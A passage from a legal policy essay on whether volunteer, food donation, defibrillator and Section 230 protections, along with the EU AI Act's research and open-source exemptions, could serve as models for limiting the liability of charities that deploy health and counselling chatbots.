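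The Act doesn't protect the organization itself. If a volunteer nurse writes the diabetes charity's insulin answers and makes a careless mistake, an injured user can't collect from the nurse but can still sue the charity. The charity can also sue the nurse, because the Act doesn't limit an organization's claims against its own volunteers. The hypothetical charity that closed over $150,000 a year in insurance and defense costs would therefore still close under this Act.

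The volunteer with the counselling tool is also unprotected, since she works for herself. She could change that by joining or starting a nonprofit. The definition includes any not-for-profit organization that operates for the public's benefit and mainly for purposes such as health or education, so a small club might qualify without tax-exempt status. But she would still have to meet the licensing condition. If a court decided that her tool provides therapy and that therapy requires a license, she would lose her protection against the claim she was worried about.

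If she loses it, a separate rule limits her liability for pain and suffering and other noneconomic losses to her share of the responsibility. If a jury awards $500,000 for such losses and finds her 10% responsible, she owes $50,000, even if the other defendants can't pay. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of willful or criminal misconduct or conscious indifference.

The most useful part for a drafter is a list of conditions that states may add. A state can require the organization to follow risk management procedures, including mandatory training. It can hold the organization responsible for its volunteers to the same extent as an employer is for its staff. It can lift the protection when a state or local official sues, which would allow attorney general enforcement like that in New York's amended chatbot bill. It can also limit the protection to volunteers whose organization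 has a "financially secure source of recovery" for the people they injure, such as insurance, a shared risk pool or enough assets of its own.

The last condition requires the volunteer's club to show that it can pay injured users up to an amount the state sets. Without it, an injured user could be left suing a group with $200 in the bank. Congress handles volunteers at free clinics differently, by making the federal government the defendant in their place. States can also give volunteers more protection than the Act does, or opt out of it for suits in their own courts where all parties are citizens of the state.

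### Donated food

The Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act protects organizations as well as individuals. Congress had earlier offered states a model law on food donation, and the 1996 Act made it binding. Under the current text, as given in FindLaw's *Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act*, a person, company or government body that donates food in good faith to a nonprofit for needy people faces no civil or criminal liability for the food's "nature, age, packaging, or condition". The nonprofit that distributes the food has the same protection. The Act covers only faults in the food, so a food bank is still liable if its van hits a pedestrian. A similar clause for chatbots could cover wrong answers but not data leaks.

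The Act originally had two gaps. ReFED's *Legal Fact Sheet*, which describes the older version, warned that gifts directly to needy individuals didn't seem to qualify. The other gap concerned nonprofits that charged the people they fed. Since Congress widened the Act in 2023, it has covered restaurants, grocers, farmers, schools and some others that give food directly to people in need, as long as the food is free. Nonprofits can now recover costs without becoming businesses by charging a "good Samaritan reduced price", which may not exceed the cost of handling and distributing the food, as ReFED explains.

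A developer that gives a charity free access to a model resembles a donor that gives food to a nonprofit to pass on to recipients. But the Act covers only "apparently wholesome" food, which must meet every legal standard for quality and labeling even if it is bruised, oddly sized or close to its date. Those standards existed long before the Act, and a grocer can check a carton of milk against them, but a charity has no comparable standard for checking a model's advice about insulin.

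The rule for food that falls short of the standards is more promising. A donor keeps its protection if the nonprofit knows about the defect, agrees to correct it before distribution and knows how to do so. Applied to AI, the developer would have to tell the charity that its model makes mistakes about doses, and the charity would have to agree to block or check those answers. The charity would also need staff who know how to do that, and many small charities would not have them. The developer would then lose its protection, which is probably right, because it would have handed a known problem to people who can't fix it.

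The Emerson Act is also unusual in defining gross negligence, which requires that the person knew at the time that the conduct was likely to harm someone's health or well-being. A volunteer who reads users' complaints and leaves her tool running may well meet that definition. A charity that never tested its bot on insulin questions probably doesn't, because it doesn't know that the bot's answers are likely to cause harm. An AI statute that copied the definition would therefore give the best protection to deployers that did the least to check for harm.

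### Defibrillators

The Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000 is the closest match to a charity offering a chatbot because it covers lay people who use a technical device, the automated external defibrillator. This portable machine analyses a person's heart rhythm and can deliver an electric shock to restore it. Under the United States Code Annotated's *Liability regarding emergency use of automated external defibrillators* (2023), anyone who uses one on a person who seems to be in cardiac arrest is immune from civil liability unless the harm came from gross negligence or worse.

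The office, airport or gym that acquired the machine is immune too, unless the harm was due to its failure to meet one of three duties. It must tell the local emergency services within a reasonable time where the machine is, maintain and test it properly, and train the employees it would expect to use it, once it has had a reasonable time to do so.

Requiring a link between the failure and the harm is good drafting because a careful owner doesn't lose immunity over a harmless missed form. A gym that kept its defibrillator charged but forgot to notify the ambulance service is still immune if a trained employee uses the device wrongly and the missing notice made no difference. But the parties may have to litigate what caused the harm, which is expensive even for a gym that wins.

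The evidence that persuaded Congress was mixed. *Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000* (2000), the House Committee on Commerce's report on the bill, includes testimony from the lawyer Richard Lazar, who blamed fear of lawsuits for the slow spread of defibrillators. He conceded that court records didn't justify the fear, but told the committee that "perception is reality." Another witness said that survival rates in Las Vegas casinos had risen from under 10% to 57% after the casinos installed defibrillators and trained people to use them. This supports defibrillators much more strongly than it supports the Act, because the casinos had installed theirs before the Act existed.

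Congress was also protecting the use of a device that leaves little judgment to the user. The machine delivers a shock only after analysing the heart rhythm and determining that one is needed, and the Act covers only machines sold in accordance with federal medical device law. The committee regarded defibrillators as safe and effective in the hands of lay people, but there is no similar finding for health chatbots.

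The immunity excludes hospitals, clinics and health professionals on duty. The committee reasoned that people who hold themselves out as health care providers should meet a higher standard, so a nurse is protected as a bystander in a shopping mall but not at work. A similar exclusion for AI would leave out a university hospital's chatbot. The diabetes charity would be a harder case because it isn't a clinic, but its users may treat it like one.

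The federal immunity also does not apply where a state already grants immunity to the same class of people, even if the state's version is weaker or has more conditions. In 2015, a U.S. House of Representatives bill still proposed a "nationally uniform baseline". Under a federal AI law built this way, a national charity whose chatbot serves all fifty states would also have protection that varies by state.

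### Why charities lost their immunity

Some advocates may want to go further and protect the organization itself from any negligence claim. American courts protected charities this way for decades, then mostly stopped.

Rutledge (1942), in *President & Directors of Georgetown College v. Hughes*, traces charitable immunity to an 1846 remark by an English judge, Lord Cottenham, in a case about someone wrongly excluded from a charity's benefits. Cottenham said that paying damages out of a trust fund would divert the money from the donor's purpose. He and his fellow judges expected the victim to recover from the trustees personally. English courts had abandoned the idea by 1871, but Massachusetts adopted it in 1876 and Maryland in 1885, apparently without knowing it had been abandoned. When a charity was a corporation, it had no trustees to sue and its directors weren't personally liable, so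 the victim could collect only from the careless employee, a result the English judges hadn't intended.

In the *Georgetown* case, a student nurse rushed through a swinging door and permanently disabled another nurse in the corridor. The hospital claimed immunity as a charity. Rutledge, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, replied that charity "in the common law... cannot be careless". He found it strange that a doctor who treated patients for free had to pay for his mistakes while the hospital didn't. If the law exempted anyone, he thought, it should be individuals, because institutions are better able to survive a judgment. Congress did roughly this 55 years later in the Volunteer Protection Act.

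Only three of the six judges joined Rutledge's broad reasoning. The other three upheld the verdict because the injured nurse was a stranger to the charity, and left open whether a patient could sue. Over the following decades, however, many states abolished or narrowed the immunity. Casebriefs' *Abernathy v. Sisters of St. Mary's* summarizes a decision in which a Missouri court called the immunity unjust to the injured and said it "tends to breed neglect and irresponsibility". The court also rejected the theory that people who accept charity agree not to sue, since a hospital patient may be unconscious or a child. A chatbot's click-through waiver has the same problem when users are 13 or in crisis.

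Insurance further weakened the case for immunity. Judges had feared that one verdict could empty a charity's funds, but an insured charity mostly risks a higher premium. One Illinois appeals court held that a charity couldn't claim immunity where its insurance would pay, while others treated the immunity as absolute. The Illinois Supreme Court took the first view in *Moore v. Moyle* (1950). Church Law & Tax's *Liability Insurance and Immunity from Lawsuits* describes a court that reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that immunity ought to make a charity's insurance cheaper.

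The Illinois rule gets money to injured people, but it also discourages charities from buying insurance, because having a policy exposes them to suits. The option in the Volunteer Protection Act avoids this problem by granting protection only where there is a way to pay injured people. A drafter who wants deployers to be insured should copy that option instead of the Illinois rule.

Hamilton, a critic of the doctrine, calls Maryland an outlier for keeping it in its traditional form. Elsewhere, charities can generally expect to be sued like anyone else, and the law firm Wagenmaker Law says this is why they adopt safety standards and carry insurance. That is a lawyer's impression rather than a measurement, but it reflects the Missouri court's worry.

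The history of charitable immunity is a reason to avoid blanket immunity. Courts abandoned the doctrine partly because charities could buy insurance. But if insurers refuse to cover AI advice, or charge more than a small charity can afford, that charity faces the same problem that concerned the Massachusetts court in 1876. In that case, a temporary protection would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

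### How well these laws fit a chatbot

The lack of an emergency rules out state rescue laws as a model, but not the laws on food donation and volunteering, since food banks and volunteer programs run for years. Scale makes the usual minimum standard of care hard to apply, though it isn't a problem in itself, since one contaminated batch of donated food can make hundreds of people ill.

Even with good safeguards, each of the invented charity's 100,000 chatbot conversations a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. The chance of at least one such harm over the year is about 63%, so the charity knows that it will probably hurt somebody. A plaintiff could argue that this knowledge alone makes the charity grossly negligent under the Emerson Act's definition, because it knew its conduct was "likely to be harmful" to another person. The charity would answer that the law means a likely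 harm to a particular person. If the plaintiff is right, every large service loses the protection, however careful it is. A bystander doesn't have this problem because she helps one person on one occasion.

The more common definition, an extreme departure from reasonable care, has a different weakness. A jury can't judge how far the charity departed from reasonable testing without knowing what reasonable testing is, and the Petrie-Flom Center notes that no court has yet set out a standard of reasonable care for AI systems. Suppose the charity asked its bot 50 questions about insulin before launch, found two dangerous answers, fixed those and opened to the public. One jury might call that diligent and another reckless. Juries have a century of cases about doctors and drivers to guide them, but almost none about chatbot testing. A statute that uses this definition should therefore give examples,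 such as launching without any tests on the most dangerous topics or ignoring a known failure.

The defibrillator conditions carry over best, although upkeep is harder for a chatbot. Only a defibrillator's battery and pads change between inspections, but a developer can replace the model behind the charity's chatbot overnight, so insulin answers that passed in March may fail in April. The condition would have to require new tests after each change of model, and the charity would need a contract that obliges its vendor to announce changes. The volunteer has an advantage because her downloaded open-weight model stays the same until she replaces it. The training condition applies mainly to the people behind the chatbot, such as the nurse who takes over hard questions.

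Some of these protections also exclude device makers. Alabama's defibrillator law protects the doctor who helps place the machine, the trainer and the site owner, but expressly excludes designers, manufacturers and sellers. Applied to AI, the same division would protect the charity that deploys a system and leave the developer liable, which gives an injured user a defendant who can pay. This would not work if the charity had agreed to indemnify the developer, because the charity would then pay for the claim the statute was supposed to protect it from. A drafter who borrows Alabama's exclusion would also have to make such indemnities unenforceable against protected deployers.

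## Borrowing from Section 230

Congress also used the phrase "Good Samaritan" in Section 230 of the Communications Act, which it passed in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230 is much broader than the rescue and volunteer laws because it covers organizations as fully as individuals and has no exception for gross negligence. Miers and Yeh want a similar protection for chatbots that talk to people in distress, so a drafter needs to know how Section 230 works and whether it already covers text that an AI writes.

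### Why Congress protected websites

In 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its finance board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for defamation. A rival service, CompuServe, had won a similar case in 1991 because, much like a bookshop, it didn't review what it carried and had no reason to know about the offending statements. Prodigy, however, screened posts for offensive language, had board leaders enforce its rules and advertised itself as a family service. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that these efforts made it a publisher, as responsible for its users' posts as a newspaper is for its letters page.

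A service that removed 90 of 100 defamatory posts could now be liable for the other ten, while a service that read and removed nothing was probably safe. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes an earlier description of this as a "perverse incentive" not to moderate.

Congress responded with two protections in *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996). Under subsection (c)(1), nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects those who provide filtering software or other technical means of restricting such material.

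The first federal appeals court to interpret (c)(1) read it broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), as the free speech group FIRE recounts. An anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and had given Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received threats, complained to AOL and sued over its slow response. The court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL knew about the posts. A narrower reading would have ended a service's protection once someone told it about a harmful post. The court reasoned that liability after a complaint would push services to delete anything that anyone complained about.

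### What a drafter would be copying

In return for immunity, Section 230 requires only that providers tell customers that parental control tools are commercially available (47 U.S.C. § 230(d)). A forum owner who ignores every complaint has the same protection as one who pays moderators. A separate law, the Take It Down Act, has since made platforms liable for leaving intimate images online after notice, according to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026).

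The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* treats commercial and noncommercial services identically, and its definition of covered services expressly includes those that libraries and educational institutions offer. A charity therefore never has to prove that it is a charity, which saves legal fees, but Meta gets the same protection as a patients' group. A safe harbor for noncommercial deployers alone would need an eligibility test, which the parties could litigate.

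Early dismissal is probably the feature of Section 230 that matters most to a small organization. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a lawsuit before the expensive stage in which each side demands documents and questions witnesses. In 2008, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that courts should resolve close cases in favor of immunity, or websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Masnick quotes the passage in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) and argues that most of the law's value lies in early dismissal.

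In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's appeal of a trial judge's decision to let many claims over allegedly addictive social media features go ahead. The court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. A service that loses its motion to dismiss must usually defend the rest of the case before it can appeal, unless the trial judge gives permission. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Sophia Cope, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that services much poorer than Meta will now have to pay to fight claims that Section 230 ultimately bars (Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

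She is right about the cost, but judges can still dismiss cases at the start. In late September, a California federal judge dismissed a suit under Section 230 over cryptocurrency scam apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

Suppose a motion to dismiss costs $40,000 and defending a case through trial costs $400,000 in total. A charity with $50,000 to spare can afford one successful motion a year. If judges wrongly deny one motion in ten and the charity can't appeal until the case ends, its expected cost per lawsuit rises to $76,000, and a single wrongly denied motion would force it to close.

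Nguyen's opinion contains a solution for drafters. She contrasts Section 230 with the PREP Act, which makes suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products "immune from suit and liability". Defendants can appeal immediately if a judge denies that immunity. A statute on charitable gift annuities, which are donations that pay the donor an income, is even more explicit. It grants "the right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery" and trial.

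That wording secures an early appeal, but it can't simplify a complicated question. A judge could tell from Zeran's complaint that somebody else had written the posts, but a complaint won't show whether a charity tested its chatbot properly. Every condition a drafter adds to a safe harbor therefore makes early dismissal harder.

### Whether it covers what a model writes

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that somebody else provided. It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (Justia, *2017 US Code*, 2017). A company that trains and runs a chatbot seems to fit that definition. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, a witness argued on this basis that the output of Claude or ChatGPT isn't the content of "another". Miers agrees, although she wants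 less liability for AI companies. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) reports that she regards them as at least partial creators of what their chatbots write.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, took the same position in 2023, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Cox said that when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Courts interpret a statute's text and don't have to follow a sponsor's later opinion, but in this case the opinion is consistent with the text.

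The contrary argument is that a model is a neutral tool directed by its user. Section 230 also covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, and courts have protected features that work the same way however people use them. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter extend this to generative AI because its output depends on the prompt and the tool works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. The argument is reasonable when a user asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a libel he has written. It is much weaker for the diabetes charity, because a user who asks how much insulin to take didn't supply the wrong dose in the answer. *When AI Talks Back* discusses Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark at a 2023 Supreme Court argument that text an AI generates "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

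Unlike a developer, a charity that deploys a model it didn't train could argue that the developer provided the answer and the charity only hosted it. This argument might work for a library that links to an unmodified chatbot. It is doubtful for a charity that writes the model's instructions, gives it the charity's leaflets and puts its name on the answers, because partial responsibility for an answer is enough to lose Section 230's protection.

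Courts have not ruled on whether Section 230 covers chatbot answers. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the status of chatbots that produce advice as a question that courts would face soon. Defendants have avoided raising it. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Character.AI didn't claim Section 230 in *Garcia*. OpenAI didn't claim it either when a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he was involved in embezzlement, and the company won under ordinary defamation law. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) suggests that AI companies don't want to risk a ruling that their output isn't speech, because they could then lose First Amendment protection as well.

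Courts deciding related questions have mostly ruled against protection. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. Another user had made the video, but the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech and allowed claims over it. Two other appeals courts had protected recommendation algorithms in 2019. If recommending another user's video counts as the company's speech, a paragraph written by the company's model has little chance of protection in the Third Circuit.

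In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal trial judge in northern California held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate content, and found no authority for the opposite view. The AI in that case only acted on what other people had written.

*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), from the same trial court, comes closest to the question of generated text. Investors lost money in a scheme that promoted a Chinese penny stock through Facebook ads with fake celebrity endorsements. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to generate some of the text and images. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes how a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns", and it added its own lines about escaping a life of "living paycheck to paycheck". Judge Richard Seeborg held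 in March that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from claims over text its own tool had written. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar suit because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread the scammers' ads.

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* as well in June, under a securities law that blocks this kind of state-law claim (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The March ruling therefore rests on allegations that nobody had to prove, and it binds no other judge. Its reasoning would still hurt a chatbot deployer, because the fraud in *Bouck* at least began with a scammer, whereas the person who asks a health chatbot a question is usually the person it harms.

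Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over design. Massachusetts' highest court allowed such claims against Instagram in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, and a New Mexico court reached a similar result in August. A direct ruling on generated content may come from the suits over sexualized images of real people allegedly produced by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. In August, the company was still trying to move one of the suits from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

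Congress could settle the matter first, and most of its current proposals would do so against AI companies. The *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have removed Section 230 protection for claims related to generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin now have a bill with the same aim. A House bill from December 2025 would exclude AI-generated content and require platforms to meet a duty of care to keep the rest of their protection (Free Speech Coalition, *Deepfake Liability Act*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment (Mondaq, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

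None of these has become law. According to Hiroki, Miers warned at a panel that a blanket exclusion for AI could also remove protection from services that use AI to rank, sort or edit other people's posts. This could affect a charity that uses AI to moderate its forum.

### Where protection ends on a charity's forum

Suppose the diabetes charity runs an online forum. A member writes that anyone with a high blood sugar reading should double their insulin. Another member does so and ends up in the hospital. Section 230 bars her negligence claim against the charity, even if three people had reported the post a week earlier. She can sue the member who wrote it, if she can identify him. If a nurse on the charity's staff wrote the post, the injured member can sue the charity, because the words are the charity's own.

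The charity is probably still protected if the member copied his advice from a chatbot, because he supplied it to the forum. A federal judge reasoned similarly when he held that Section 230 prevented California from making platforms remove election deepfakes that users had posted (Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*).

Next, the charity adds an AI that hides dangerous posts. If it misses the insulin post, the charity is in Prodigy's position, which Congress wanted to protect. If the AI hides a harmless post and the author sues, (c)(2) and the *Ryan* ruling help the charity. The charity could still be liable for what it says about the filter. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise to remove fake profiles of her. Announcing that "our AI removes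 all unsafe advice" would expose the charity to the same claim, and a "medically checked" label on a post would be the charity's own statement. If the AI also recommends posts to particular members, a court in California would probably protect the charity, but one in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit, might not.

Finally, the charity lets the AI answer members' questions. If the AI finds three relevant posts and quotes them, it works like a search engine. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that immunity often survives when AI extracts quotes or snippets. If the AI instead writes that "most members double their dose", protection probably ends, because no member wrote that sentence. A court is even less likely to protect an answer that the model composes without using the posts. The charity could then be liable for bad advice that it could safely host if a patient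 had written it.

### A similar shield for mental health chatbots

Since Section 230 probably doesn't cover chatbot answers, Miers and Yeh's proposal would need a new statute. Miers told Brown that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity because developers and users both shape the output.

The best reason for a safe harbor is that it would remove the penalty for trying to prevent harm, as Congress did for Prodigy. Suppose the volunteer adds a detector to her counselling tool that catches 95 of every 100 conversations in which a user mentions suicide. If a family sues over one of the other five, the family's lawyer can argue that she knew about the danger because she had built software to look for it. Part of the *Bouck* ruling shows that this worry is realistic. Meta argued that it couldn't have known about the fraud because software, not people, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg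 called this response "confounding" and allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the review gave Meta actual knowledge. Tushnet objects that he penalized Meta for having automated review instead of none. Seeborg did limit the point to ads so absurd that even a cursory look would have raised suspicion.

The comparison with Prodigy is limited, though. CompuServe avoided liability because it didn't moderate users' posts, but a jury could find a volunteer negligent for releasing a counselling tool without crisis detection. Negligence law therefore already gives her a reason to build the detector, while the law before 1996 gave Prodigy no such reason to moderate.

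An unconditional shield would also protect her if she ignored her users' complaints, just as AOL kept its protection after Zeran complained. Victims would be worse off than under Section 230. Masnick defends that law partly by arguing that victims can still sue whoever wrote the harmful post, but a chatbot's answer has no other author to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh made this point about AI libel, writing that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse" for the victim. A shield for deployers alone would still let victims sue the developer, but the volunteer's users would often have no claim against the developer of an open-weight model.

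Copying Section 230 would also displace state law, because the section overrides inconsistent state and local laws. A federal shield with the same clause could stop New York's attorney general from enforcing the amended chatbot bill if it passed. The Volunteer Protection Act, by contrast, lets states add conditions. A broad shield would also be hard to take back. The witness before the Senate Commerce Committee fears that if courts mistakenly extend Section 230 to AI, correcting the mistake will take another generation.

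A drafter could borrow the idea behind (c)(2) but not (c)(1). The statute would provide that a deployer isn't liable merely because it tried to detect a crisis or block a dangerous answer, and that a plaintiff can't use the safeguard as proof that the deployer knew a particular user was in danger. An injured user could still sue over the answer itself. This would remove most of the legal risk that comes from adding safeguards, but the hypothetical charity would still pay $150,000 a year for insurance and legal defense. If the clause also covered what the chatbot does after it detects a crisis, it would protect a deployer whose chatbot ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide, which is the behavior Miers and Yeh most want to prevent.

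## Borrowing from the EU AI Act's open-source and research exemptions

Unlike Section 230 protection, which depends on who wrote the harmful words, the exemptions in the European Union's AI Act depend on a system's purpose, license and potential for harm. The Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" systems and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It places almost no requirements on most other software.

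The Act's terms can mislead an American drafter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The diabetes charity had a chatbot built and put its name on it, so under the Act it is probably a provider, which has heavier duties than a deployer.

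### Research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A researcher who uses an ordinary chatbot in a study can't claim the exemption for the chatbot, because it wasn't developed specifically for research. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces recital 25, which confirms this, although recitals explain a law's purpose and don't bind courts. "Sole purpose" excludes a tool that scientists build partly to run a clinic. "Put into service" means supplying a system for its first use or starting to use it oneself, which doesn't obviously include publishing it.

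Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that this last gap exposes ordinary scientists to the Act's requirements. Machine learning conferences encourage researchers to post their code and models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Posting a model there could count as placing it on the market, because the Act's definition includes free supply. A researcher could therefore train a model under the exemption and lose it by uploading the model with her paper. If the system were high-risk, she would have to meet the same risk management and documentation requirements as a company, with fines of up to €15 million for violations.

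The best objection is that placing something on the market requires a commercial activity, and a scientist publishing a paper isn't in business. Wernick and Meding disagree. They think the AI Act uses "commercial" broadly enough to include professional work. They cite the European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, under which commercial activity depends on how regularly somebody supplies a product and with what intentions. A nonprofit can be engaged in commercial activity under the guide, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count. Their reading seems a stretch for a doctoral student who uploads one model, but less so for a university lab that releases a new version every few months with corporate partners.

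They also answer two other objections. The first is that EU law protects freedom of science, and they reply that the legislators wrote specific research exemptions and left publication out. The second is that the Act is product safety law and so doesn't reach science, and they reply that it also protects fundamental rights. They report no case of a regulator pursuing a researcher, so they have shown only that the law is unclear, but that may be enough to make a university's lawyers advise against publishing.

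Article 2(8) is wider in one way. It exempts any research, testing or development before a system is placed on the market or put into service, whether a university or a company building a product does the work. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A team could therefore run old patient records through its software under the exemption, but couldn't let nurses use the software on current patients.

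### Open-source systems and models

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Those duties cover chatbots, so the volunteer would have to make sure European users of her counselling tool know they are talking to a machine, even if she published all of its code. The Act imposes few duties on other systems anyway, so inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the exclusion as largely a formality.

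To qualify as open source, a license must let users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. It may require them to credit the original provider and to redistribute the software on similar terms, according to recital 102 (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm). The European Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models on July 18, 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that they aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, licenses that allow only noncommercial or research use don't qualify, so a charity's free model would lose open-source status if its license barred companies from profiting from it.

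This complicates the advice that Wernick and Meding give researchers. They suggest publishing a model instead of a working system, stating that it is only for research and not for high-risk uses, and requiring people who download it to agree to those terms. These steps may help a researcher under Article 2(6), but she would probably lose the open-source exemption by using a research-only license. Wernick and Meding also concede that such disclaimers won't work for a system that poses obvious risks to health.

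Under Recital 103 of the AI Act, a component also loses open-source treatment if its provider charges for it or monetizes it in another way, such as by selling technical support. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that is free for academics but not for businesses. Merely posting a component in an open repository isn't monetization. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, are an exception.

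The full recital, as DATUREX reproduces it, treats the use of personal data as monetization unless the only purpose is to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the diabetes charity publishes its chatbot's code for free but uses the conversations to choose whom to ask for donations, it loses open-source status, which is reasonable. Read literally, though, the recital also takes that status away if the charity uses the conversations to find and correct wrong answers about insulin, because accuracy isn't on the list. A court might well avoid that result, since the charity earns nothing from the corrections. An American drafter who copies the wording should add safety and accuracy to the list.

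Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also covers three narrower provisions. One is an exemption in Article 25(4), which requires anyone who supplies a part for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. People who publish tools or components under an open-source license are exempt, so a programmer who releases a filter that detects suicidal messages under such a license has no such duty to a hospital that installs it. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so the developer of an open-weight model still has the duty.

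Article 53(2) excuses developers of open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The license must be open, and the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public. Recital 104, in the copy DATUREX publishes, explains that the developer must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 54(6) excuses such developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither provision covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

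These exemptions help developers more than they help charities. A charity's vendor may even be worse off, because the developer no longer has to provide documentation that could have explained where the model tends to fail. With open weights, the vendor can test the model on its own, but only if it has the staff.

### Why being a charity doesn't help

None of these exemptions depends on charitable status. Article 2(10) comes closest to protecting hobbyists, but it covers only the duties of deployers who are individuals using AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". It exempts the volunteer when she asks a chatbot about her own insomnia, but not when she offers a counselling tool to the public under her own name, because she is then acting as a provider and Article 2(10) doesn't mention providers. She could argue that hobbyists don't place products on the market,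 but the Act also covers putting a system into service, which its definition doesn't limit to commercial activity.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk status matters much more than nonprofit status. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the evaluation of eligibility for essential public benefits by public authorities or on their behalf. If a city hires a charity to run an AI system that decides on housing benefits, the system needs the same risk management, data checks, record-keeping and human oversight as a company's would. The charity also has a duty that most companies don't. Article 27 requires public bodies and private organizations that provide public services to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems. Other private deployers are generally exempt, apart from some in lending and insurance.

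The city's benefits chatbot is harder to classify. If the city intends it only to explain the rules and the appeal process, it probably isn't high-risk. If it collects a resident's income and family details and tells her she doesn't qualify, it comes much closer to evaluating eligibility, even if an official makes the final decision.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the main exemptions unchanged when it took effect on July 27, 2026. It rewrote Article 25(4) but kept the exception for open-source components, and added fines for suppliers who break the rule. The bigger change was that it postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. The duty to tell users they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since August 2026.

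The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized enterprises use simpler technical documentation and quality management. A small charity could benefit, but EU law defines an enterprise by its economic activity, whatever its legal form. A charity that sells nothing may therefore have more trouble claiming the relief than a software company of the same size. Wernick and Meding want public research institutions to receive the same support as small businesses, because these institutions also have limited legal staff.

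### A triage tool from laboratory to hospital

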